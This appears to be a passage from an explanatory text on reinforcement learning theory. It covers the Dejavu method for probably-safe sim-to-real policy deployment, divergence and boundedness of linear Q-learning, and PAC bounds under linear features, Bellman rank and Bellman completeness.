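Testing a new policy on the real system may be dangerous. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) therefore tests a simulator-trained candidate using only runs of an older policy that is already operating safely. Its method, Dejavu, gives more weight to runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.6, that step multiplies the weight by 1.2.

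Dejavu uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's expected cost in reality. It deploys the candidate once that limit is low enough, and the limit stays valid however often the engineer checks it. A poor simulator produces worse candidates or makes the test take longer, but it doesn't make the test less reliable.

The candidate must stay close to the old policy. A factor of 1.2 at each of a hundred steps gives a weight of about 83 million, so a single run could dominate the estimate. With a factor of 1.02, the weight is only about 7. The proof assumes a known limit on these weights, which Dejavu enforces by cutting off larger ones. If this removes a lot of weight, the estimated cost can be too low.

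Dejavu divides a fixed failure probability among its tests to cover an unlimited series of deployments. In the simplest version, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The staged construction that combines convergence with a PAC guarantee uses the same method.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks, with 20 training runs each and a total failure probability of 10%. A second simulator stood in for the real system, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older testing method was also safe but hardly improved its policy. An algorithm that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

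Dejavu's guarantee concerns cost and doesn't show that a deployed policy is near-optimal. It requires a safe policy to start from, independent runs and an environment that doesn't change.

### What remains when a neural network replaces the table?

Most simulators have far too many states for a table. An 84-by-84-pixel grayscale image with 256 shades can take about 10^17,000 forms. A bound proportional to the number of states is then too large to be useful. The lower bounds are also proportional to the number of states, so a better algorithm can't help unless the environment has structure it can exploit.

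The usual solution is function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable weights, such as a neural network, computes the action values. In the simplest case, each state-action pair has d known features, and its estimated value is their weighted sum. The convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer applies, because it requires a separate table entry for every pair.

An example with one weight w shows how value estimates can diverge. State 1 has feature 1 and state 2 has feature 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. State 1 always leads to state 2, where the run ends, and all rewards are 0. With γ = 0.99 and step size 0.1, an update in state 1 has the target 1.98w and multiplies w by 1.098. If the learner updates only state 1, the weight grows more than 10,000-fold in 100 updates, although the true values are 0. An update in state 2 multiplies w by 0.6. A learner that follows complete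 runs makes both updates equally often, so its weight shrinks toward 0.

In 2024, Sean Meyn proved that the weights in Q-learning with linear features, which researchers had long believed could diverge in general, stay bounded if the learner explores in a particular way. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) showed how fast the weights approach a bounded set. The learner takes a random action with a small fixed probability and otherwise tends to choose actions with high estimated values. The influence of the initial weights fades, but the bound on the weights' average squared size also contains a constant that doesn't shrink. When the learner instead stores a separate value for each state and action in a table, the same paper proves that the error in those values tends to 0.

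Showing that the weights stay bounded is much weaker than an asymptotic guarantee. The weights may keep changing forever within the set, and the theorem doesn't limit how poor the resulting policies are. It may be impossible to do much better efficiently without further assumptions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kane and others that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even if the optimal action values are exactly linear in the known features.

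PAC bounds still hold under stronger assumptions. If the rewards and all transition probabilities are linear in the features, Steier reports a bound of order d³H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, that does not depend on the number of states. With d = 10 features, H = 100 steps and ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible value, the bound is a billion episodes before constants.

More general results replace d with other measures of complexity. One is the Bellman rank, which is the rank of a table showing how badly each candidate value function violates the Bellman equation on the states that each policy reaches. If this rank is low, the violations under a few policies determine those under all the others, so the learner can rule out bad candidates without visiting every state. The Bellman–Eluder dimension covers a wider range of problems.

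Many of these results also assume Bellman completeness, which means that putting any function the formula can represent into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function the formula can also represent. Steier notes that one can rarely check this in practice, and warns that applying the linear bounds to features from an arbitrary deep network can create false confidence. One possible check is to fit value functions to data from a random policy and measure how badly they violate the Bellman equation on new data. If the violations grow with the length of the runs, the features are inadequate.

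The puck-pushing experiment illustrates the gap between the tabular theory and practice. The policy received four coordinates and chose two numbers. Dividing each coordinate into 100 intervals and each output into ten would give 10 billion state-action pairs. Sampling each pair just once would take 500 times the 20 million steps that Wagenmaker and colleagues used to train the exploration policies. Their neural networks could learn from fewer steps because they generalize from one position to nearby ones, but no PAC bound covers that training.
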